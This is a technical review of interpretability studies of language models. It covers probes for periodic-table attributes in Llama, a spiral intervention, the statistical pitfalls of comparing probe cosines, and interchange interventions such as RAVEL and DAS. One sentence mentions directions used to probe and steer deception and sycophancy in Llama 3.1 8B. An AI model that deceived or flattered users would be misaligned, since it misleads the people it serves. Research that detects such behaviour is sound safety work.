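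The output tokens also limit how well regression can perform. Lei and Cooper used the unembedding matrix to estimate the last-layer vectors that would produce the tokens for 1 to 50, then fitted a linear formula to predict the numbers from these vectors, with an R² of 0.98. The vectors do not lie exactly in numerical order along any direction, so a linear probe might not score perfectly even if the model answered every question correctly.

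### Questions and continuations

The fifth measurement changes the style of the prompt but not the attribute it asks for. Lei and Cooper calculated

ΔR² = R² on continuation prompts − R² on question prompts

for five numerical attributes at relative depths from 0.6 to 1.0. The difference grew with depth. The increase was significant in 12 of 15 combinations of model and attribute, with a median τ of 0.55, and it was slower in the larger models.

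The requested fact is the same in both prompt styles, so the late layers must respond to something besides the requested attribute. Lei and Cooper explain the difference by linguistic structure. After "The atomic number of Al is", the next token should be "13". After the question, the next token is usually "The", and the model does not need the number until a few tokens later, when attention can retrieve it from "Al" again.

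This supports a version of selection in which the late layers prioritise the information needed to predict the next token, even over the attribute requested in the prompt. Lei and Cooper found two related signs of a shift towards the output. With the logit lens, the correct number ranked high only in the later layers. The middle layers concentrated attention on the tokens that carry the fact, while the later layers spread it over more of the prompt.

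### The spiral at layer 20

Chemists sometimes draw the periodic table as a spiral, so that atomic number increases along the curve and elements of the same group line up from one turn to the next. Lei and Cooper's intervention tested whether the hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B arrange the elements in such a spiral. They tried to construct an element's hidden state from its position on the spiral.

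They gave each element coordinates built from its atomic number r, its period p and an angle θ that completes a full turn every 18 steps, one for each group. In a spiral of constant width, the coordinates are (cos θ, sin θ, r). In one that widens as it rises, they are (r cos θ, r sin θ, r). The procedure for magnesium was as follows:

1. Collect the hidden states for the other 49 elements at layer 20 and reduce them to 30 dimensions with PCA.
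2. Fit a linear map, with matrix W and constant **b**, from these states to the elements' coordinates.
3. Average the 49 states to get **m**, and find the coordinates of this average, **z** = W**m** + **b**.
4. Take the difference between magnesium's coordinates **f** and **z**, translate it back into a change in the hidden state, and add it to the average: **m** + W⁺(**f** − **z**), where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, the closest available substitute for an inverse.
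5. Undo the PCA, insert the result in place of the hidden state at the element's token in "In the periodic table, the atomic number of magnesium", and see which number the model gives.

The model therefore has to answer from a state that the researchers built from magnesium's position and the hidden states of other elements. They repeated this for all 50 elements and several shapes.

| Shape | Coordinates | Answers within 2 of the true number | R² |
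|---|---|---|---|
| Line | r | 38% | 0.89 |
| Grid | r, group, p | 48% | 0.81 |
| Flat spiral | r cos θ, r sin θ | 40% | −0.14 |
| Spiral of constant width | cos θ, sin θ, r | 70% | 0.76 |
| Widening spiral | r cos θ, r sin θ, r | 72% | 0.82 |
| Line with shuffled atomic numbers | r shuffled | 10% | 0.01 |
| Spiral with shuffled angles | cos θ, sin θ, r, with θ shuffled | 20% | 0.64 |
| Widening spiral, prompts about plain numbers | r cos θ, r sin θ, r | 48% | −0.49 |

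The shuffled shapes show that the method's success depends on the choice of coordinates. Always answering 25 would come within 2 of the correct atomic number for five of the 50 elements, so the shuffled line does no better than a constant answer. Shuffling only the angles cuts the success rate from 70% to 20%, even though the spiral keeps its three dimensions and the correct atomic numbers. The angle must therefore match something in the hidden states.

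For the last control, Lei and Cooper replaced the elements with the numbers 1 to 50 in a prompt about Arabic numerals. The widening spiral then worked in 48% of cases instead of 72%, which suggests that it does not simply reflect how the model represents numbers. According to a summary in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), Kantamneni and Tegmark showed in 2025 that three mid-sized models represent integers with a different shape, a helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which they use to add and subtract. A period of 18 suits the periodic table but has no special role in ordinary counting.

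The evidence for one exact shape is weaker. With 50 elements, the difference between 70% and 72% is a single element. Two other shapes, which used the period rather than the atomic number as the height, reached 60% and 62%. The straight line has the highest R². Its answers tend to be roughly right but seldom close, while the spirals produce many close answers and some that are far off.

Lei and Cooper preferred to count close answers because a large numerical error does not correspond to a large distance between tokens. In the last layer, for example, the estimated vector for "10" is closer to the one for "40" than to the one for "21".

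The spiral supports the idea that the model represents related attributes together, but it is not evidence that their directions overlap. In the coordinates of the constant-width spiral, atomic number runs along the axis and the angle is measured in a plane perpendicular to it. The experiment also does not test causal separation, because it changes the atomic number and the group together and then prompts the model only for the atomic number. To test causal separation, researchers would have to change the angle alone and prompt the model for both the atomic number and the group.

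Lei and Cooper intervened at layer 20 of 80, a quarter of the way through the network and well before the layers where the probes suggest the most overlap. They chose that layer because the errors fell until about that point and rose sharply after layer 30, when the model began to produce words instead of numbers. They think that by then other tokens may already have determined the answer. The failure of later interventions is therefore not evidence that the spiral has lost its shape.

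### From the preprint to the article

The preprint presented the cosines and the linear maps in a section on the change "from superposition to separation". Lei and Cooper dropped that section from the article, which they submitted to the journal *Digital Discovery* in August 2025. The article uses the linear maps to help explain why middle layers are good at recalling attributes that the prompt does not ask for, and it interprets the late decline in R² as "a shift toward specialized representations". It presents the cosines in an appendix as support for the same conclusion. The article lists among its main contributions the comparison of regression with classification and the growing influence of linguistic structure.

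The abstract of *Do Llamas See the Periodic Table in 3D?*, a version of the study listed by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, does not mention a separation of attributes either. According to the abstract, the deeper layers sharpen the distinctions between categories and take in linguistic context. The results remain and still point in the same direction, so the change is not a retraction, but the revised claim fits the data better. The linear maps and the non-matching prompts suggest that the hidden state favours one attribute over the others. "Specialized" can describe such a state, whereas "separate" suggests that several attributes are still present and have moved apart.

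### Tests beyond chemistry

Lei and Cooper acknowledge that their prompts concern only chemical elements and that testing shapes chosen in advance may oversimplify non-linear interactions in the model. Nobody appears to have repeated all the measurements with another family of models or another subject, but several studies from 2026 test parts of the pattern.

The closest parallel to the non-matching prompts is in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, where Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a map of the night sky in seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 70B. They used 188 stars, constellations and other objects in 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". At each layer, they reduced the last token's hidden states to a few principal components, fitted a linear formula for position in the sky, and tested it on an object left out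 of the fit.

In six of the seven models, the best R² reached 0.65 to 0.85 with at most eight components, and the typical error was as low as 12 to 21 degrees. When the prompts were about other matters, such as an object's age, temperature or role in mythology, the map almost vanished from the first eight components. With 32 components a weak signal appeared, but it faded in the later layers.

This supports selection in models from several developers, and the test is fairly strict because it uses unseen objects. But a failed probe doesn't show that a model lacks information about an attribute, because the information may lie outside the few directions that the probe examines. The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, showed little trace of the map, yet when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it directly for coordinates, it placed more than 70% of the objects within one degree.

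A rise and fall across depth also appears with colours, musical pitches, tastes and emotions. Singh and Chopra (2026) studied these in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* without training probes. For colour, they compared the distances between hidden states for different colours with people's judgements of how similar the colours look. In two Llama models and Gemma-7B, this match grew, peaked at an intermediate layer and then declined.

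There were exceptions. In Qwen-3-4B, the match for colour recovered briefly in the deeper layers before falling again. Emotions kept much of their arrangement to the end, and the results for taste were noisy. The comparison gives some support to the idea that orderly arrangements are clearest in the middle of the network, but it cannot show whether two attributes separate, because it covers the values of only one attribute at a time, such as red and orange.

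Evidence from materials research is mixed on whether middle layers encode numerical properties well. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to predict properties of chemical compounds, then trained probes on every layer. For the band gap, which determines how easily a material conducts electricity, probes on intermediate layers were at least as accurate as the models' written answers.

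For the dielectric constant, which describes how a material responds to an electric field, the probes' typical error was 6 to 7, compared with 2.3 for the written answers, and no layer's probe was as accurate as the written answers. Most of the difference came from compounds with unusually high values. When Venugopal and colleagues considered only compounds close to the average, the probes' error was 0.9 to 1.6 times that of the written answers. Probing the middle layers may therefore work well for some numerical properties but poorly for others.

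*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) tests whether two numbers are further apart in a model's hidden states when they have different numbers of digits, as 99 and 100 do. In six models, a formula that added a jump at these boundaries described the distances better than a purely continuous one at every main layer tested. The number of digits is visible in the written number, unlike an element's group, so the model has less to work out. Still, the result means that categories can emerge before the late layers, and that a continuous middle and a categorical end are not a general rule for how language models represent quantities.

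## What the angle between two probes shows

The cosines between Lei and Cooper's probes fall near the output. This supports angular separation only if the angle between two probes follows the angle between the two attributes, which it often doesn't, even when both probes are perfect.

### Exact probes at the wrong angle

Take a layer with two dimensions that stores two attributes, with values y₁ and y₂. Raising the first by one moves the hidden state by **a₁** = (1, 0), and raising the second by one moves it by **a₂** = (0.6, 0.8). These are the attribute directions, and their cosine is +0.6. The hidden state is

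**h** = y₁**a₁** + y₂**a₂** = (y₁ + 0.6y₂, 0.8y₂)

A probe reads y₂ by multiplying the second coordinate by 1.25, so its weights are **w₂** = (0, 1.25). The first coordinate is y₁ + 0.6y₂. A probe for y₁ removes the 0.6y₂ by subtracting 0.75 times the second coordinate, so its weights are **w₁** = (1, −0.75). Both probes are exact, and the cosine between their weight vectors is −0.6.

The sign flips because an exact probe for one attribute must be orthogonal to the other attribute's direction. As **a₂** leans further towards **a₁**, **w₁** has to turn further away from **a₂** to stay orthogonal to it.

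Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a probe can point in a very different direction from the attribute it reads. In one construction, all attribute directions include a common component, and all probes include a different one. If these common components are three times as long as the individual parts, any two attribute directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two probes. Each probe still reads its own attribute almost exactly, although its cosine with that attribute's direction is only about 0.1.

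Such arrangements need long vectors. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readouts are nearly exact, each probe points along its own attribute direction and different attributes are nearly orthogonal. The lengths therefore provide information that the cosine between two probes leaves out.

### Filters and patterns

Probe weights also depend on everything else that varies in the layer. For a probe fitted by least squares, the weights are

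**w** = Σ⁻¹ Cov(**h**, y)

Here Cov(**h**, y) measures how each coordinate of the hidden state varies with the attribute, and the covariance matrix Σ measures how the coordinates vary with one another. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ tilts the weights away from variation unrelated to the attribute.

Suppose a layer has three dimensions and two attributes, with values y₁ and y₂, are stored along the orthogonal directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The wording of the prompt adds the same random amount n to every coordinate, so the hidden state is (y₁ + n, y₂ + n, n). The exact probes are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Their cosine is 0.5 because both subtract the third coordinate to cancel n. If n disappears in a later layer, the exact probes with the smallest norm are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and their cosine is 0, even though the attribute directions were orthogonal in both layers.

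Haufe and colleagues described this problem for brain imaging in 2014. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that they distinguished filters, which correspond to probe weights, from patterns, which correspond to attribute directions.

Haufe and colleagues also gave a formula for turning one into the other, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies to brain signals:

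A = Σ W Σ_ŷ⁻¹

The columns of W are the probes' weights, and Σ_ŷ is the covariance matrix of their readings. In the two-dimensional example, the formula turns (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) back into (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

Filters and patterns point in very different directions in real language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The median cosine between a probe's weights (the filter) and its pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes, with a median cosine of 0.99.

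When the cosine between a probe's weight vector and its attribute's pattern is 0.30, only 9% of the weight vector's squared length lies along the pattern. If this is true of two probes, the angle between their patterns can directly contribute at most 0.09 to the cosine between the probes. Nearly all the rest comes from the parts of the weights that do not point along either attribute.

The distance between a probe and its attribute can also change with the noise. For the classifier studied in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026), the cosine between the learned weights and the true signal is

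1 / √(1 + (C/σ)²)

where σ is the amount of noise at right angles to the signal and C depends on the noise along it. If C is 1, the cosine is 0.89 when σ is 2 but only 0.45 when σ is 0.5. A quieter layer can therefore yield a probe that is further from the attribute direction.

### Two alternatives to the ordinary cosine

Some researchers weight the cosine by the covariance of the hidden states, which gives a measure called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

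**w₁**ᵀΣ**w₂** / √(**w₁**ᵀΣ**w₁** × **w₂**ᵀΣ**w₂**)

Mahalanobis cosine similarity reduces the influence of directions in which the hidden states barely vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used it to predict how well a probe for one kind of truth, such as logical truth, would work on another, such as ethical truth. It predicted the results with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the finding to more models, layers and concepts, and derived it mathematically for two classes of equal size whose probe readings are normally distributed.

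The measure equals the correlation between the two probes' readings. It is well suited to comparing probes for similar concepts, but it cannot reveal angular separation. In the two-dimensional example, it is 0 if the attributes vary independently, even though the attribute directions have a cosine of 0.6. For perfect probes of atomic number and period, it would be 0.94 at every layer, because that is the correlation between the two attributes.

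Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a different measure in 2023, the causal inner product. They noted that a model's predictions depend only on the dot products between the last hidden state and the unembedding vectors. Stretching every hidden state along one direction and shrinking the unembedding vectors along it to match would change the angles but not the predictions. The ordinary angle therefore depends partly on the coordinates the model uses.

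"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" redefines the dot product so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, are orthogonal. For two directions **u** and **v** in the space of the unembedding vectors, the new product is **u**ᵀG⁻¹**v**, where G is the covariance matrix of those vectors across the vocabulary. This makes sense at the last layer. At layer 40 of 80, another 40 layers transform the hidden state before the unembedding is applied, so there is no particular reason to use the same matrix there. A right angle under this measure is also weak evidence that a model separates two attributes, because the measure is designed to produce right angles.

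### How much similarity chance can produce

In d dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, so 99.9% of pairs fall within

±3.29/√d

With 8,192 dimensions, this gives a band of ±0.036, and Lei and Cooper treated any cosine outside it as a sign of a meaningful relationship between two attributes.

That baseline is too narrow for Lei and Cooper's probes, because their weights can't point in every direction in the layer. They used support vector regression, which builds the weights by adding and subtracting the hidden states in the training data. With 550 prompts, the weights span at most about 550 dimensions, which widens the band to ±0.14. In the middle layers, the 11 prompts about each element also produce similar hidden states, so most of the variation is between the averages for the 50 elements, which differ along at most 49 dimensions. If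 the probes effectively lie in those 49 dimensions, the band is ±0.47. A cosine of 0.3 would then be well within the band, even though it is far outside the original one.

The band's true width is uncertain because hidden states vary more in some dimensions than in others. Ying and colleagues found that their truthfulness data had an effective dimension below 100 in Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same number of dimensions as Lei and Cooper's model. At 100 dimensions, the band would be ±0.33.

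The change in cosines from layer to layer could support the hypothesis even if the size of any one cosine does not, as long as the effective dimension stays steady. A band of ±0.47 at both layer 40 and layer 75 could not by itself explain why many pairs of attributes have lower cosines at layer 75.

Researchers can check this by calculating the variance λᵢ of the hidden states along each principal component and then the effective dimension at every layer:

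D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here Σ means a sum. If 49 components have equal variance and the rest have none, D is 49. If one component accounts for nearly all the variance, D is close to 1. If D rose from 49 to 500, the typical absolute cosine between unrelated probes would fall from about 0.11 to 0.04, so a drop of that size in the late layers could occur without any change in the attributes.

The baseline can change between parts of a model, as it did in a study of an image generator. In *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) trained probes for 229 attributes of everyday objects, such as whether an object is dangerous. They compared the cosines between probe weights with the similarities between people's ratings. In the text encoder, which processes the prompt, 3.7% of attribute pairs were related according to the probes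 but not the ratings. In the output of the network that generates the image, 20.2% were. They concluded that attributes become more entangled on the way to the image, the opposite of the pattern in Llama.

However, Braunstein and colleagues used about 120 principal components for the text encoder and between 1,550 and 1,950 for the output. They judged each cosine against shuffled versions of the weights, so the threshold depends on the number of components. The formula for random vectors gives a threshold for positive cosines of about 0.15 in the text encoder but only about 0.04 in the output. Some of the increase may therefore come from the lower threshold.

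Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they compare brain regions. Diedrichsen, Ridgway and colleagues (2011) warn in *Comparing the similarity and spatial structure of neural representations* that noise and non-specific activity strongly influence the correlations between activity patterns, and that both can differ widely between regions. Both can also differ between layers of a language model.

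### How the cosine can fall without separation

**Correlated attributes.** The correlation between atomic number and period is the same at every layer, so it cannot cause a change on its own. It can do so in combination with noise. Suppose the two attribute directions are exactly orthogonal and the layer adds equal random noise in every direction. When the noise is strong, the best probe for atomic number also relies on the period direction, because period is a useful second clue. When the noise is weak, the probe hardly needs that clue. For a correlation of 0.94, the least-squares formula gives:

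| Noise variance, relative to the variance of each attribute | Cosine between the two probes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 |

If later layers represent both attributes more cleanly, the cosine drops sharply even though the attributes were orthogonal from the start.

Switching from weights to patterns does not solve this problem if researchers calculate each pattern separately. The pattern for atomic number then includes some of the period direction, and vice versa. If the two attributes had orthogonal directions but their values had a correlation of 0.94, the two patterns would have a cosine above 0.99.

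Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues found this kind of overlap in image classifiers (*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, 2025). When they used patterns to represent concepts, those that often occur together in photographs of celebrities, such as a beard and a necktie, had similar directions. After they adjusted the directions with a penalty for overlap, the directions were almost orthogonal and still detected the concepts nearly as well. The model did not change, so directions that detect the same concepts well can have very different angles between them.

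**Regularisation.** Many probes, including support vector regression, penalise large weights to avoid fitting noise. In ridge regression, a common example, the penalty enters the formula in the same way as noise variance. Hidden states tend to grow longer with depth because every layer adds to them. If they became ten times longer, their variance would be a hundred times greater, and a fixed penalty would be a hundredth as large relative to it. This alone could move two probes from the first row of the table to the last, unless researchers rescale the hidden states at each layer.

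*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that least-squares probes trained without the penalty put most of their weight on directions in which the hidden states barely vary and the apparent link to the attribute is mostly sampling noise. Two such probes could therefore have a cosine near zero regardless of what the model represents.

Lei and Cooper trained each attribute's probe on prompts whose answer is that attribute. In the late layers, the model is producing different answers to the two attributes' prompts, so the hidden states may vary along different directions. The cosine between the probes would then fall because the two sets of hidden states have diverged, even if atomic number and group have not moved apart within any single hidden state.

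In some layers, a few coordinates vary much more than the rest. Suppose two attributes have the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with a cosine of 0.5 because they share the third coordinate. If noise is strong but equal in every coordinate, the best probes point almost along these directions. If a late layer adds very large unrelated variation to the third coordinate, the best probes give that coordinate almost no weight and become roughly (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The cosine between the probes falls to about 0, while the cosine between the attributes remains 0.5.

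**Fading information.** Once an attribute is no longer readable, a probe fits only noise and its weights become random. Before that point, they become less reliable. If r₁ and r₂ are the cosines between two versions of each probe trained on separate data, the expected cosine between the two probes is roughly

true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

If the true cosine is 0.5 and the reliability of both probes falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the measured cosine falls from 0.40 to 0.15. This effect probably explains little of Lei and Cooper's result, because their prompts asked for the attribute being probed, and it stayed readable to the last layer. The effect would be a serious problem for a study that avoided the previous confound by training both probes on prompts about only one of the attributes.

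### A stronger test

A better experiment would use the same hidden states for every attribute and estimate the attribute directions directly. For atomic number and group, researchers could fit

**h** = **c** + y₁**a₁** + y₂**a₂** + noise

at each layer and calculate the cosine between **a₁** and **a₂**. Fitting both attributes together corrects for the correlation between them, provided they are not almost perfectly correlated. For an attribute with two categories, the difference between the average hidden states plays the same role. These directions are also more stable than probe weights. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the least similar pair among five versions of the same direction had a median cosine of 0.99 for mean differences, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for weights.

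It would help to choose elements for which the attributes are uncorrelated. Groups 1, 2 and 13 to 18 in periods 2 to 4 form a complete block of 24 elements, all among the first 50. Every group appears once in every period, so the correlation between group and period is exactly zero, but less than half of the data remains. No such block exists for atomic number and period, because atomic number always rises from one period to the next.

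Researchers who compare probe weights need a permutation test, rather than the range of cosines expected between random vectors. They would shuffle the attribute values among the elements, keeping each element's set intact, so that magnesium might receive tin's atomic number, group and period. They would then train new probes, calculate the cosines at every layer, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

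Keeping each element's values together when shuffling the labels matters because it preserves the correlations between attributes. If the averages for the 50 elements varied equally along all 49 dimensions and the probes fitted them exactly, the cosine between two probes would equal the correlation between their labels, even after shuffling. The baseline for atomic number and period would then be 0.94 instead of 0. A cosine of 0.6 would be below that baseline, although it would look like strong overlap against Lei and Cooper's band.

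Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, check whether a probe has learned the attribute or memorised examples. Researchers assign each chemical element a random number, keep it the same in every prompt, and train a probe to predict it. If prompts about magnesium appear in both the training and the test data, the probe can succeed by recognising magnesium. Putting all prompts about an element in either the training or the test data prevents this.

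Chance may also be too low a standard for a probe's accuracy. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares probes with a classifier that uses only surface features of the prompt. The best probe scored 0.97, 17 percentage points higher than that classifier. For the periodic table, a similar baseline might use the spelling of the element's name and the wording of the template.

Categorical probes that use softmax need one more correction, because adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes the cosines but not the predictions. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) therefore subtracted the average weight vector before computing the cosines.

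Their results also offer another explanation for overlap. They studied a model trained on the board game Othello, where 192 probe directions represent the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. They could reconstruct these directions almost perfectly from one set of vectors for the squares, another for the states, and a learned rule for combining them. Directions for an element's attributes might similarly overlap because they come from a common structure, such as the element's position in the periodic table.

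To test for a trend across layers, researchers could draw many random samples of elements, with replacement, and recalculate the whole curve for each sample. This avoids treating neighbouring layers as independent. Lei and Cooper's Mann–Kendall statistic would summarise the trend in each curve, and the spread of that statistic across samples would show how much the result depends on particular elements. A fall in the cosines between attribute directions would support angular separation if it appeared in nearly all samples and not in the permuted data.

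Even a carefully estimated attribute direction may not be the one the model uses. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared directions estimated by mean differences and by logistic regression in Llama 3.1 8B. Mean differences had more influence on the model's judgements about deception and high-stakes situations, but a form of logistic regression worked better for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Testing whether one attribute can change without the others therefore requires interventions.

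## Interventions that change one attribute at a time

To test causal separation, researchers change one attribute inside the model and then ask the model about the others. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the standard test, *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models). In Llama 2 7B, they found that a city's country became easier to change on its own with depth until halfway through the network, where it was most separable. Under Lei and Cooper's hypothesis, overlap would be greatest at about that depth.

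### Swapping part of a hidden state

The test uses interchange interventions, which replace part of a hidden state with the value it takes on another input. Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain subspace of a layer holds a city's continent. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the hidden state at "Tokyo".
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and pause at the same layer.
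3. In the hidden state at "Paris", replace the part that lies in the subspace with Tokyo's part and keep the rest.
4. Run the remaining layers. If the subspace holds the continent, the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia".
5. Make the same swap in "People in Paris speak". If the subspace holds nothing but the continent, the answer is still "French".

Tokyo is the source of the new value and Paris is the base that receives it. Three scores summarise the results for an attribute A over many pairs of entities:

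Cause(A) = share of questions about A that the model answers with the source's value

Iso(A) = share of questions about other attributes that the model answers with the base's original value, averaged over those attributes

Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

A swap that has no effect scores about 0 on Cause and 1 on Iso, for a Disentangle score of 50%. A swap that changes every attribute of Paris to Tokyo's scores about 1 on Cause and 0 on Iso, which also gives about 50%. So only scores clearly above 50% are evidence of separation.

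### Learning which part to swap

Researchers rarely know the right subspace in advance. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it from examples. Let the rows of a matrix W be k directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. The swap is then

**h**_new = **h**_Paris + WᵀW(**h**_Tokyo − **h**_Paris)

where WᵀW keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. Training starts from random directions and adjusts W, but not the model, to reduce

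L_Cause = −log(probability of the source's value when the prompt asks about A)

Nothing in this objective discourages side effects. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a multi-task form, which adds a second term:

L_Iso = −log(probability of the base's original value when the prompt asks about another attribute), averaged over the other attributes

The sum of the two rewards a subspace that carries the continent and leaves the language alone.

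The result of this kind of swap depends on the angle between the attribute directions. In the two-dimensional layer from the discussion of probes, for example, the directions **a₁** = (1, 0) and **a₂** = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. Suppose both values are 1 higher in the source than in the base, and the aim is to transfer only the first.

| Direction of the swap | Change in the first value | Change in the second value |
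|---|---|---|
| Intended result | +1 | 0 |
| (1, 0), the first attribute's direction | +1.6 | 0 |
| (0.8, −0.6), the first attribute's probe direction | +1 | −0.6 |

One swap isolates perfectly but overshoots, and the other transfers the right amount but disturbs the second attribute. No choice of W avoids both errors here. A swap that carries **a₁** over completely and **a₂** not at all would need WᵀW**a₁** = **a₁** and WᵀW**a₂** = 0, and then

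**a₁** · **a₂** = (WᵀW**a₁**) · **a₂** = **a₁** · (WᵀW**a₂**) = 0

so the two directions would have to be orthogonal. A high Disentangle score is thus some evidence of angular separation too. It isn't proof, because a model's answer may survive a small error, and because in a wide layer the learned subspace can compensate by using dimensions that later layers ignore.

### Results for Llama 2 7B

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has four to six attributes; for cities they are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Huang and colleagues kept 2,800 entities whose attributes Llama 2 7B usually predicted correctly, and made every swap at the last token of the entity's name. They tested each method on entities held out from training and, separately, on held-out prompts.

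| Method | Disentangle score, new entities | Disentangle score, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole hidden state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Subspace found by linear probes | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Selected neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Swapping its features or the probes' subspace did not work clearly better than a swap with no effect. For the probes, this fits the earlier finding that the best direction for reading an attribute is often poor for changing it.

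For new cities, ordinary DAS scored 73.0% on Cause and 51.3% on Iso, while the multi-task form scored 57.1% and 89.8%. Training for isolation removed most of the side effects but made the intended change fail more often, a trade-off that the averages don't show.

With verbs, the trade-off was so severe that neither method could reliably change one attribute alone. On new verbs, multi-task DAS scored 90.2% on Iso but only 8.8% on Cause, so its swaps changed almost nothing. Ordinary DAS transferred the past tense in 92.0% of cases, but its Iso score was only 11.9%. It probably transferred the whole verb, including the form "walks" and the definition, because a past tense such as "walked" almost completely identifies the verb.

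Among the attributes of cities, all five supervised methods had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude, but language and continent could be separated. Iso is an average over five other attributes, so total failure on one of them lowers the score by only 20 percentage points. Country can therefore have a good score despite a bad result for language.

Latitude and longitude show that attributes can be hard to separate without being strongly correlated, since Huang and colleagues included them as a weakly correlated pair. Both are expressed as a number of degrees. The model may also represent them together as a position on a map, much as Prieto and colleagues' small network did for American cities.

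### Separation by half depth

Huang and colleagues tracked the country attribute through the model's 32 layers. In the earliest layers, multi-task DAS found subspaces that failed on new cities. From layer 8 onwards, Cause was fairly high. Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. They concluded that attributes gradually separate with depth. For the other four entity types, they took their results from layer 7, less than a quarter of the way through the model.

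A likely explanation is that the early hidden state at "Paris" mostly identifies the name, and later layers use it to look up facts, so changing the identity changes every fact that depends on it. Once these layers have added the country and continent to the hidden state, a swap can replace one without changing the other.

Does this contradict the hypothesis? It agrees that attributes separate with depth but places the change much earlier than Lei and Cooper did.

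However, the two studies looked at different tokens. Lei and Cooper worked mostly at the last token, which in Agarwal's experiment determined the answer only in the second half of the network. At half depth, the token "Paris" could already hold facts that can be changed one by one while the last token was still receiving the information needed for the answer. The studies also tested different kinds of separation, since Lei and Cooper's cosines do not measure the side effects of a swap. RAVEL is therefore evidence against the broad hypothesis that the middle layers entangle related attributes at every token, but it does not show what happens at the last token.

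Repeating the swaps in the late layers would cause problems at both tokens. At the entity's token, Agarwal's results showed that late swaps have almost no effect, because the information has already moved to other tokens. This lack of effect is enough to push Iso towards 1, so an increase in Iso is meaningful only while Cause stays high.

At the last token, the next word depends mainly on the attribute the prompt asks for. If the late layers no longer represent the country when a prompt asks for Paris's language, swapping the country subspace there will not change the answer "French". Iso would then be high because the model had selected the language and dropped the country, not because both attributes were present and could be changed independently.

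### Newer models

In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose the tokens and the subspace for each swap. They applied it to Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers. HyperDAS reached an average Disentangle score of 84.7% across the five entity types, compared with 76.0% for multi-task DAS. For cities, HyperDAS raised Cause from 55.8% to 70.8% and Iso from 77.9% to 93.9%. Both methods separated the attributes of cities best at around layer 15, so the peak near half depth is not limited to Llama 2.

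Most of the improvement depended on reading and writing at different tokens. In three-token city names, HyperDAS usually took the new value from the last token of the source's name and inserted it at the second-to-last token of the base's name. A version that had to select tokens the same way in both names averaged 76.9%, barely better than multi-task DAS. Deeper in the model, at layer 29, HyperDAS still read from the source's name but often inserted the value elsewhere in the base prompt, for example at punctuation in prompts formatted as computer data. This is further evidence that changing the entity's own token in late layers has little effect.

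HyperDAS provides less evidence about the angles between attribute subspaces than its scores might suggest, because it makes every subspace by reflecting the same fixed 128-dimensional one. Each reflection alters only one direction, so any two of the resulting subspaces share at least 126 dimensions. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors defining these reflections were similar across all attributes of cities, most of all for latitude and longitude, although each attribute formed its own cluster. Attributes can evidently be controlled separately even when their subspaces overlap almost completely, but most of that overlap comes from the method rather than from Llama.

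Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included RAVEL's questions about the continent, country and language of cities in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. The answer should change in half of the test cases and stay the same in the other half, so the score resembles the Disentangle score. They trained DAS on the same mixture, which rewards isolation as well as transfer. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) later added the scores of random subspaces of the same size. The table gives the best layer for each method.

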